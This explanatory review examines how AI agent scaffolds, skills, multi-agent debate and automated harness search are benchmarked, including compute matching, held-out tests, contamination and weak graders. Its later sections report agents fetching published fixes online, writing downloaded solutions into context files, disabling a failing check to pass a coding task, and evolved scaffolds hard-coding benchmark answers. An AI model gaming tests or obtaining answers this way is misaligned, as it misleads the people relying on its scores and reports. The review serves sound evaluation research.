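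The opshin project's file did save time. It warns agents that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average duration fell by 23%. Khatri noticed this only after looking at the data, and it involves only five tasks, so it needs a proper test. Still, it suggests how Lulla and colleagues could be right about speed while Gloaguen and colleagues are right about success. A warning about a slow command saves time on any task, but it rarely determines whether the final code is correct.

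### Skills and how closely they fit the test

A skill describes how to do one kind of job, so its content can be much closer to the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, while skills the models wrote themselves brought no gain on average. According to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), the benchmark had 86 tasks from 11 professional fields, including healthcare and manufacturing, and the results came from 7,308 runs with seven combinations of agent and model. Random variation between runs can't explain such a large average gain over so many runs.

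How much skills help a user depends on how well they fit the user's work. Every task in SkillsBench comes with its own skills, but a person who installs a library of skills will often have only ones written for slightly different jobs. If 30% of someone's tasks had a skill that fit as well as those in the benchmark, and the other skills neither helped nor hurt, the average gain would be 0.3 × 16.2, or about 5 points. It would be lower if unsuitable skills distracted the agent.

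The benchmark has also changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used version 1.1, which has 87 tasks, and found that only 79 of them were in an earlier set of 86. Some of those 79 had new instructions, skills or environments. The older published scores are therefore no longer a fair baseline, and a new skill-writing method needs its own run without skills.

*Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on held-out tasks from two benchmarks. One covers agent workflows, and in the other, agents discover scientific laws by experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol studied how three other models handled about a tenth of the tasks and wrote down what it had learned. The three models then attempted the remaining 387 tasks.

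In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol used the same experience to write "meta-skills", which describe what support a model needs and when. It then used them to build a new scaffold for each test task, with its own tools, memory and checks. The table gives the average over the three models and two benchmarks, and the range of changes across those six combinations.

| What the model received | Average score | Change from the basic scaffold, lowest to highest |
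|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold | 51.4% | |
| Free-form notes | 51.2% | −14.0 to +13.6 points |
| Structured skills | 54.4% | −3.4 to +12.3 points |
| Meta-skills as text | 53.3% | −3.4 to +5.9 points |
| Custom scaffold, built without meta-skills | 56.4% | −3.8 to +15.9 points |
| Custom scaffold, built with meta-skills | 65.3% | +3.0 to +30.5 points |

Skills given as text added at most 3 points on average, far less than in SkillsBench, though the tasks and models also differed. Free-form notes changed scores by almost nothing on average, but they raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 13.6 points on the workflow tasks and lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's by 14.0 on the science tasks. The Wharton report found the same pattern on a smaller scale.

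The comparisons above the last row rule out some explanations for its large gain. The same meta-skills did little as text, and a custom scaffold without them gained only 5 points, so the combination seems to matter. But GPT-5.6 Sol read each test task before building the scaffold for it, and the models' token budgets did not include that work. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation, or from the builder being more capable than the models it helped. Qian and colleagues partly address the difference in capability with three tests in which one model both built and used the scaffold. In those tests, the meta-skills added an average of 18.7 points over a scaffold built without them. Checking the effect of the extra computation would require a compute-matched baseline.

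### Active controls

A skill or an instruction could raise a score just by making the prompt longer. *HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large experiments with an active control for this. The small model Qwen3.5-9B attempted 2,133 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, under six sets of instructions, each run with three random seeds.

With the full instructions, the model completed 65.7% of the tasks. It scored 23 to 25 points lower with neutral text of the same token count, so length alone can't explain the result. This comparison doesn't show whether any plausible guidance would have helped as much, but the researchers also tested parts of the instructions separately. The model completed 62.0% of the tasks with only a paragraph about the particular type of chore and 49.2% with only general advice.

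The model also used fewer tokens with the full instructions, about 31,000 per task compared with 39,000 when it had only the general advice, presumably because it took fewer unnecessary steps when told what to do.

Jiang and colleagues developed the instructions on training tasks from the same benchmark, so the test measures how well they work on new chores of familiar types. The contrast with context files is still striking, but differences between the models may explain much of it. A 9-billion-parameter model in an unfamiliar simulation can gain a lot from a paragraph of instructions, while a frontier model working on Python code can find most of what it needs by reading the project.

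### Taking components away

In an ablation, the apparent value of a part depends on what else is present. In the household simulation, general advice added about 7 points over neutral text when it was the only guidance, but only 3.7 when the paragraph about the type of chore was already there. Both figures are correct, but a developer deciding whether to delete the advice needs the second, because the paragraph will still be there.

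Jiang and colleagues' main invention is a component that skips unnecessary calls to the model. Once an agent has written a program, its next steps are usually predictable, such as compiling the program and then running the tests. Their software, HarnessMM, stores these steps, each with a condition such as "the build succeeded". When the condition holds, it carries out the step without calling the model again.

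On 98 short programming problems, adding HarnessMM to DeepSeek Harness raised the pass rate from 71.4% to 85.7% and cut token use by 88%. In Codex, the pass rate stayed at 90.8% and token use fell by 30%. Most of the reduction in Codex must have come from something other than the stored steps, because they replaced a call to the model only 18 times in 98 tasks and the total number of calls fell by just 5%. Jiang and colleagues say that the package also changes how the scaffold manages context and finishes a task.

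Their ablation tested the stored steps by switching them off. On 257 other programming problems in DeepSeek Harness, the complete version solved 93.8% with 13,170 tokens per task, and the version without stored steps solved 95.3% with 16,190. The difference in success is four tasks and could easily be chance, so the only measurable effect of the stored steps is a reduction in tokens of about 19%. In a separate comparison on the same problems, the original DeepSeek Harness used 53,980 tokens per task, so the modified scaffold used 70% fewer even without its main component.

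The benefit also depended on the model. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the first DeepSeek Harness comparison with MiMo-v2.6-pro, which already solved 96.9% of the problems, the pass rate rose by 1 point instead of 14. Token use still fell by 62%. On 560 questions from a mathematics competition, their version for that benchmark matched the original's accuracy but used 28% more tokens, because most of the tokens came from the model's own reasoning and the add-on added more text.

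Qian and colleagues' results vary between models in a similar way. On the workflow tasks, the custom scaffold with meta-skills raised Gemini 3.6 Flash from 37% to 68%, but Qwen3.8-Flash, which started at 70%, gained only 3 points. A strong model can often find another way to do what a missing component did, as Claude Opus 5 did in Liu and Han's tests, so an add-on that helps a weaker model a lot may do little for a stronger one. But a model's starting score doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain. On the science tasks, Gemini and Qwen started within 2 points of each other, yet the structured skills raised Gemini's score by 12.3 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.7.

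## Reasoning scaffolds compared at equal computation and on new tasks

Some scaffolds raise a model's score by making it do more work on each task, for instance by answering several times, reviewing its answer or debating with other agents. Comparing these scaffolds with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation shows whether the extra work explains the whole gain. Other scaffolds come from an automatic search that tries many designs and keeps the one with the highest score. Testing these on held-out tasks shows whether the gain extends beyond the tasks used in the search.

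### How four methods spend extra computation

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is the simplest of these methods. The software asks the model the same question k times in separate calls and returns the most common answer, so it costs k times as much as a single answer. If the model has a probability p of getting a yes-or-no question right, a majority of five independent answers is right with probability

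p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

This probability is 68% when p is 60%, but 32% when p is 40%. Voting helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on the others. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or letters. Two correct bug fixes rarely contain the same code, so a coding agent needs another way to choose, such as running tests or asking a model to judge the candidates.

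In self-correction, the model answers, reviews its answer for mistakes, and then answers again with the review in its prompt. One round takes three calls and two rounds take five. The later calls also use more computation because they include the earlier text.

In a debate, several agents, often copies of one model, first answer separately. In each later round, every agent reads the others' latest answers and may revise its own. A vote or a final call to the model then settles the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as a debate:

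k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and an r of 0.2, the debate uses as many tokens as 23 separate answers. A test that compares the debate with a single answer, or even with a vote among five answers, gives the debate far more computation.

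Automatic scaffold search, which many papers call harness evolution, does most of its work before anyone uses the result. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe the loop:

1. A coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of all the scaffolds tried so far.
2. It works out why they failed and writes one or more new scaffolds.
3. The software runs each new scaffold on a set of search tasks and saves the results.
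4. After a fixed number of rounds, the developers keep the best scaffold.

A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. The winning scaffold may also use more computation on every later task, for example because it takes a vote among several answers.

### Early claims for self-correction and debate

Several early papers reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that in some of these tests, software checked each answer against the answer key and asked the model to revise only the wrong ones. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

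Most of that gain requires no skill at finding mistakes. Each question has five options, so a system that knows its first choice was wrong and makes two different guesses among the other four will find the right one half the time. Guessing this way at random would have raised the score to 87.9%. When Huang and colleagues took away the answer key, the score fell to 38.1% after one round of review and 41.8% after two, because GPT-3.5 often replaced a right answer with a plausible wrong one. GPT-4's score fell only from 82.0% to 80.0% on 200 questions, a drop that could be due to chance.

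They also found that an earlier study had compared a debate among three agents with a vote among only three answers, although the debate used nine responses, since each agent gave a first answer and then responded in two rounds. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the debate scored 83.0% and a vote among three answers scored 82.5%. A vote among nine answers, which used as many responses as the debate, scored 88.2%.

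A third problem was a weak starting prompt. In one task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly tell it to use all of them. The review step did tell it clearly, and the share of words used rose from 44% to 67%. With a clear instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

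These models are now very old, and agents today can often check their work by running it. But the same experimental mistakes are still easy to make, and the 2026 studies of multi-agent systems and scaffold search look for them.

### One agent or several at the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five multi-agent designs, all given the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Four models answered questions that require combining several facts. In the sequential design, a planner split the question into steps for a chain of agents. In the ensemble, agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer. The table gives the average accuracy across the models and two sets of questions.

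| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the single agent had almost no room to reason. Debate may have done better there because the budget did not count messages between agents. From 1,000 tokens up, the single agent was ahead on average, though only slightly at 10,000. The best design also depended on the model. On the harder set of questions, with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% as a single agent.

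Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write after reading C. Because M comes from C, it can't hold more information about Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. However, real models overlook things in long or confusing text, and a good summary can help them. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential design beat the single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes another gap in this kind of argument. A real model can also gain from more computation on the same information, so only experiments can show whether debate or voting uses that computation better.

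The case for several agents is stronger when a task divides naturally into parts. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) created financial puzzles in which a different agent could handle each investor's trades. At a similar cost, GPT-5 scored 57.0% with a vote among five answers and 96.5% in a hand-designed multi-agent system. The researchers built the puzzles to suit this approach, and ordinary code coordinated the agents and picked the winning investor, so the number of agents may not explain the whole gain.

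Automatically designed systems did much worse in the same study. They rarely beat a vote among five answers, even at up to ten times the cost, although some beat it on very hard mathematics with the strongest models. Half of the 14 workflows that one search method produced just asked the same question three times and combined the answers.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran a preregistered comparison between a single agent and a team with a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser. Both handled simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The team had a limit on output tokens, based on the single agent's usage. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other.

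An earlier study had suggested that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In the two combinations where this rule most clearly predicted a benefit, the team of agents scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team was seriously handicapped, though, because its coordinator never saw the tools' descriptions and its database agent carried out only about a quarter of the ordered changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose that this broke one of their preregistered conditions for a valid test. They built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. The result is evidence against that particular team, but a better connected one might have done much better.

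### When a debate beats voting but loses to a placebo

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the system was compared with several sampled answers instead. Only 15 of those 53 wins had been too large to be easily explained by chance. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so these counts don't show how often such systems fail in general.

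The audit's rule for reading unequal comparisons applies to any scaffold. If a baseline matches the new system using no more computation, the new design wasn't needed. A comparison supports the claim that the design was needed only if the new system beats a baseline that used at least as much computation.

Even a compute-matched baseline can mislead. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiments, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B each received part of the evidence for a four-way choice. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote with almost the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. In an active control, where the agents read messages about unrelated questions, the score was 24.8%, about what random guessing would give, so debate's advantage over the vote isn't good evidence that communication helped. The partial evidence pointed to a wrong option, and almost any distraction made the agents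 less likely to choose it. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%.

The control used 48% more tokens than the debate, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, they give no reason to think that the agents benefited from what the other agents wrote.

### Searching for a scaffold and testing it on the same tasks

Lee and colleagues used their search to improve a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds the search started from. They searched and reported scores on the same 89 tasks, explaining that the benchmark is too small to set tasks aside for a separate test. They say they checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. But the gain amounts to one or two tasks, and picking the best of many noisy scores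 could easily produce it by luck.

The evidence from other tasks is better. On 200 new mathematics problems, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. Four of the five models had not been used in the search that produced the scaffold. A plain keyword search over the same solved problems reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from looking up solved problems, whichever method was used. On nine new text-classification datasets, another evolved scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative.

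Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave scaffold search the two checks it had lacked. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same minimal scaffold, with one command-line tool, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling made five separate attempts and chose one.
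- Sequential refinement made five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the one before.
- Scaffold evolution ran all the tasks, revised the shared scaffold, and repeated this for five rounds.
- Scaffold revision for each task, which the researchers call harness scaling, rewrote the scaffold separately for every task between attempts.

The agents never saw the benchmark's test results in one experiment, while in another the results were used to guide the revisions and select the final answer. Pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts. All figures are averages over the three models and two runs.

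| Method | No test results | With test results, pass@1 | With test results, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revision for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without test results, the evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the one it replaced. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Parallel sampling, with the model choosing among its own answers, helped all three models. Sequential refinement helped two of the models a little and hurt GPT-5.4. It resembles the old self-correction method, except that these agents could also run commands and see errors.

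The test results changed the scores in two ways, by showing the agents what to fix and by identifying any attempt that had succeeded. Parallel sampling has the same figure in both columns because of the second effect. An attempt that passes the tests is selected as the answer, so one success in five is enough, and the score rises even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Huang and colleagues described this answer-key problem.

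The fairest comparison of scaffold evolution with parallel sampling is therefore 79.0% against 82.0%, since both figures count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. In single attempts, the evolved scaffold beat the original by only 2.1 points. If the search had produced a much better design, the single-attempt score should have risen more.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. If runs varied as much here as on the 87-task coding benchmark mentioned earlier, the difference between two of these averages would have a standard error of about 2.0 to 2.4 points. Parallel sampling's 4.9-point lead without test results is probably real, but its 3-point lead with them may not be. Even in the unchanged starting scaffold, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other.

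The equal budget also puts scaffold evolution at a slight disadvantage, because its search can be done once and the result reused, while sampling needs five attempts on every new task. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to pick the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

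With only 34 tasks, the experiment could have missed a true gain of several points. It also used a different search method and ran only five rounds, while Lee and colleagues typically run about 20. A longer search might find something that transfers, but developers who claim that theirs did can now check this with a simple test.

### Games where revising the scaffold helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that better scaffolds help little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. So they used unfamiliar games, which give the agent constant feedback, to compare sequential refinement in a fixed scaffold to revising the scaffold for each game.

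On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent that could rewrite its memory, skills and tools scored 77.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3% for the fixed scaffold. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2% and 21.1%. Both models improved by about 80% in relative terms, or by 34 and 17 percentage points. The agents wrote tools that compared successive screens or marked routes. With the rewritable scaffold, Opus did better on 19 games, worse on four and the same on two, so a few lucky games could hardly explain its higher score.

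The gain averaged 11% on five other long games from the EdgeBench benchmark. This is weaker evidence, since GPT-5.4 improved on only three of them.

The agents had equal action limits on ARC-AGI-3 and equal time limits on EdgeBench, but neither limit fixes the number of tokens used. An agent that writes tools between moves may do more computation per move, which could explain part of the gain.

These results are consistent with the flat result on held-out tasks, because the agent adapted its scaffold to the game it was playing. A player is allowed to learn from the game, and the score comes from play rather than a hidden answer key. The experiment shows that revising a scaffold during a long, unfamiliar task can be a good use of computation, but it doesn't test whether the finished scaffold would help with the next game.

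### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* is a method for estimating where a scaffold search got its gain. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measure four scores: the old scaffold, the new one, the old one with as much computation as the new one uses, and the new one with its detected shortcuts disabled. Then

extra computation T = S(old, with matched computation) − S(old)

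overfitting O = S(new) − S(new, shortcuts disabled)

general improvement G = S(new, shortcuts disabled) − S(old, with matched computation)

Extra computation, overfitting, and general improvement add up to the whole gain. Suppose the old scaffold scores 40 and the new one scores 60. The old one reaches 48 when given the same computation as the new one, and the new one drops to 52 without its shortcuts. Extra computation then accounts for 48 − 40 = 8 points, overfitting for 60 − 52 = 8, and general improvement for at most 52 − 48 = 4. A developer who reported only the 20-point gain would overstate the improvement in design at least fivefold.

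An AI agent searches the new scaffold for shortcuts, such as fixed answers or rules that exploit how the benchmark's creators built the tasks. A person reviews the agent's findings and how it matched the computation.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, using 11 models, three search methods and four benchmarks. The gain on the search tasks was statistically significant in 21 of the settings. In those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 settings.

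The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The table groups the published shares for the 21 settings.

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | General improvement, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
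| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

If each benchmark counted equally, the share for overfitting would be 44% instead of 54%, and the share for extra computation would be 22%. Neither set of averages is a good guide to what a search would do on other kinds of work.

In the most extreme case, on ALFWorld, the search expanded a 66-line scaffold for the tiny model Qwen3.5-0.8B into a 503-line program that never called the model. The program contained a table of where objects are usually found and fixed recipes for each chore, and it solved every task used in the search. Claude Opus 4.8 had written it, so the score reflected Opus's knowledge of the benchmark rather than the small model's ability.

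That program also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, because they followed the same rules. Held-out tasks reveal overfitting only if they lack the quirks of the search tasks. LiveMath had a similar flaw. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option was that another option was right but a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always correct. All three search methods found the pattern. The test questions had the same pattern, and one evolved scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered all 53 questions with such an option but only 22 of the other 71.

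### What the attribution can miss

The overfitting figure is a minimum, because the audit can only disable shortcuts that it finds and can separate from the rest of the code. The gain from any other shortcut counts towards G, so G is an upper limit. On SWE-bench Verified, the method attributed the whole gain for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B to possible general improvement, yet both models did worse on held-out tasks than they did with the original scaffold. Luck may explain part of this, because the search kept the best of many candidates on just 48 tasks, and when the audit finds no shortcut, any gain from luck also counts towards G.

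Deciding what counts as a shortcut takes judgement. A rule that food is usually in the fridge would help a household robot in many kitchens, but a table of this simulator's object names would not. The 503-line program is excellent for someone who only needs to do these simulated chores, and it needs almost no computation to run.

The result also depends on how the researchers match computation. In one SWE-bench setting, the compute-matched baseline counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, instead of any of two. A user without tests to identify the successful attempt could not obtain that gain, so the share of the improvement attributed to extra computation may be too high in that setting.

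The percentages also depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose the old scaffold scores 40, the new one 60, the compute-matched baseline 55 and the version without shortcuts 48. Overfitting is then 12 points and extra computation 15. Together they make 27 points, more than the total gain of 20, so G is −7. Ding and colleagues assign the overfitting share first and limit the others to what is left, so they would report 60% overfitting, 40% extra computation and no general improvement. The original scores are more informative because they show that the old scaffold with more computation scores within 5 points of the new one.

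### When extra computation is worth paying for

A gain from extra computation is real if it carries over to new tasks and users can get it in the same way. A programmer with good tests can, but someone with a legal question usually has no such test, so a score that relied on one would mislead them. Even a programmer's tests may miss faults that a benchmark's tests would catch.

Price also matters. If each attempt costs $1, making five attempts instead of one at each of 100 tasks adds $400. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, parallel sampling without test results solved 4.1 more tasks per 100, or about $98 for each extra solved task, not counting the cost of having the model choose among the answers. With test results, it solved 14.4 more, at about $28 each. The $28 would be lower if the agent stopped as soon as an attempt passed.

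A scaffold search can use less computation than parallel sampling in the long run, if the scaffold it finds works on new tasks. Trying 60 scaffolds on 89 tasks takes 5,340 attempts, plus the computation needed to write the scaffolds. Parallel sampling with five attempts uses four extra attempts on every task. If the searched scaffold gave the same gain on new tasks in a single attempt, then after about 1,335 tasks it would have saved as many attempts as the search used.

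## Contaminated benchmarks and answers found during the test

A comparison can mislead even with equal computation and held-out tasks if the agent can get the answers without solving the tasks. The model may have learned them in training. The agent may find them during the run, on the web or in its working files. The scaffold's developer may also have put them in a prompt or a file, on purpose or by accident. These are all forms of contamination. Even without a leak, a lenient grader can distort the comparison by giving credit for work that doesn't solve the task.

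Contaminated benchmarks and answers found during the test need different remedies. Blocking internet access doesn't remove answers the model memorized in training, and new tasks offer little protection if the agent can download their solutions during the test.

### How contamination changes a difference

Two scaffolds that share a model also share its memory, so the effect of memorised answers might seem to cancel out. It doesn't. Suppose the model has memorised the fixes for 40% of the tasks and passes those tasks in both scaffolds. On the other 60%, the old scaffold solves half and the new one solves 60%, a true gain of 10 points. The total scores are 40 + 30 = 70% and 40 + 36 = 76%, so the gain appears to be 6 points. If m is the share of tasks memorised and g the true gain on the rest,

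measured gain = (1 − m) × g

The test also loses statistical power, because only 300 of 500 tasks could reveal a difference.

Contamination can also create a gain from nothing. Suppose two scaffolds both solve 50% of tasks unaided, but only one lets the agent look up the published fixes, and it finds them for a random 30% of tasks. It would have solved half of those anyway. With r as the share of tasks looked up and p as the unaided pass rate,

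false gain = r × (1 − p) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 points

Developers can create this kind of inequality by accident. For example, OpenCode has a tool for fetching web pages, while a model in mini-SWE-agent would have to think of downloading them from the command line.

A model's memory of benchmark answers could also favour one scaffold over another. When OpenAI tested models for contamination, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a Django bug from only the task's ID number. The prompt had asked directly for the fix, so this doesn't show that the model would recall it during ordinary work. But a scaffold that named the agent's folder after the task might help the model recall the fix.

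Faults that affect every agent distort scores more than rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. This is reassuring for someone choosing between agents with very different scores, but less so for a developer claiming a 2-point gain, because gaps that small can change without much effect on the ranking.

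### Answers found during the run

Liu and Han let agents use the internet in their early runs on SWE-bench Verified. They later searched the agents' tool calls for signs that an agent had fetched the published fix, such as the code change itself or the corrected file. Agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched it in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and in 310 of those they went on to edit a file. Agents using Claude models had fetched it in only 4 of 445 attempts.

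Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that could be scored, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If the lookups caused that whole difference, they raised the average score by about 18 points. But the agents chose when to search, so the tasks in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs and enforced the offline rule at the network level instead of through the prompt.

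CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found far fewer cases when it searched its old logs in 2025. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 solved two by reading newer versions of the code, and the other four models solved none that way. On 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, GPT-5 found solutions online in three instances and o3 in one. CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed some cases.

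The gap between 2 tasks in 498 and 71% of attempts is probably due more to the models than to the benchmark, so a tester can't assume that a low rate with one model will hold for the next.

Agents can also find answers in the files they are given. Some SWE-bench tasks came with a project history that contained the fix and other later changes. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 read later changes, but never the fix for the task it was working on. CAISI's own test setup also leaked one Cybench answer, in a configuration file that agents could open.

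### Answers placed in the scaffold

Terminal-Bench has published an account of leaderboard entries that broke its rules. One agent, OB-1, carried encrypted solutions inside its program. Another, Pilot, uploaded each task's test files during set-up. Its developer called this an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both agents from the leaderboard.

A third agent, ForgeCode, began each task by writing a context file for itself. In several runs, it downloaded the task's solution and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those runs to zero but did not call them cheating by the developer, because it uses that word only when the submitter alters the test or supplies the answers. The context files would have looked like a very effective add-on to anyone who saw only the original scores.

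The leaked TAU-bench examples mentioned earlier were in a file of demonstrations that overlapped with the benchmark's tasks. Every model in that scaffold saw the same demonstrations, so a comparison between models might have looked fair. In a comparison with another scaffold, the effect of the leak would have been mistaken for the effect of prompt design. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that switching between TAU-bench's four native scaffolds changed one model's average reward by as much as 0.267. Evaluators should check what is in the prompts before crediting a gap like that to better design.

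The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check by the models' developer. The developer found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating, through leaked project histories or web searches. It removed the histories, then had a model and human reviewers examine the logs, and found no significant cheating. The patched tasks are useful to everyone, but the finding of no significant cheating comes from a company checking its own models.

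### Graders that accept wrong work

A grader checks for a measurable sign of success, which agents can produce without completing the task. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a test of website navigation. When asked how long a route would take, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes". The grader marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that clearly didn't fix the problem. In one, the bug made a check in the program fail, and the model disabled the check. On a benchmark where agents must exploit a particular security flaw to crash a server, GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

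*The Double Measurement Confound* describes an even weaker grader. In its benchmark, agents must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, and the grader scored the form of the submission and the agent's own report. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. With that grader, an add-on that told the agent to write better reports could raise the score without the agent retrieving any more records.

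The scaffold hid the problem by doing nearly all the work, including retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for the leading models. When the researchers had the models do those tasks and compared the submitted records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 to zero, though neither change was enough alone.

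### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with tasks taken from 12 open-source Python projects. Many tasks had vague instructions or unfair tests, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) announced the resulting subset of checked tasks. AI companies soon made it a standard part of their launches.

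The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated why it wasn't rising faster. Besides the faulty tests described earlier, it found signs that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from Django's release notes.

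OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a separate judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks, including exact fixes. This proves that they had been exposed to those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to each model's score. OpenAI still stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

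OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, and the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Reviews assisted by AI agents found 200 faulty tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because public code changes were not made for that purpose.

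### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 changed

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI tried to repair the benchmark instead. They fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The most common repair, on 228 tasks, was to the grading set-up or the environment. Another 119 tasks had tests that checked for something missing from the instructions. In one, the agent had to list Mac applications, and the test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to remove the ending ".app". No system had solved this task before the repair, and all five they tested solved it afterwards.

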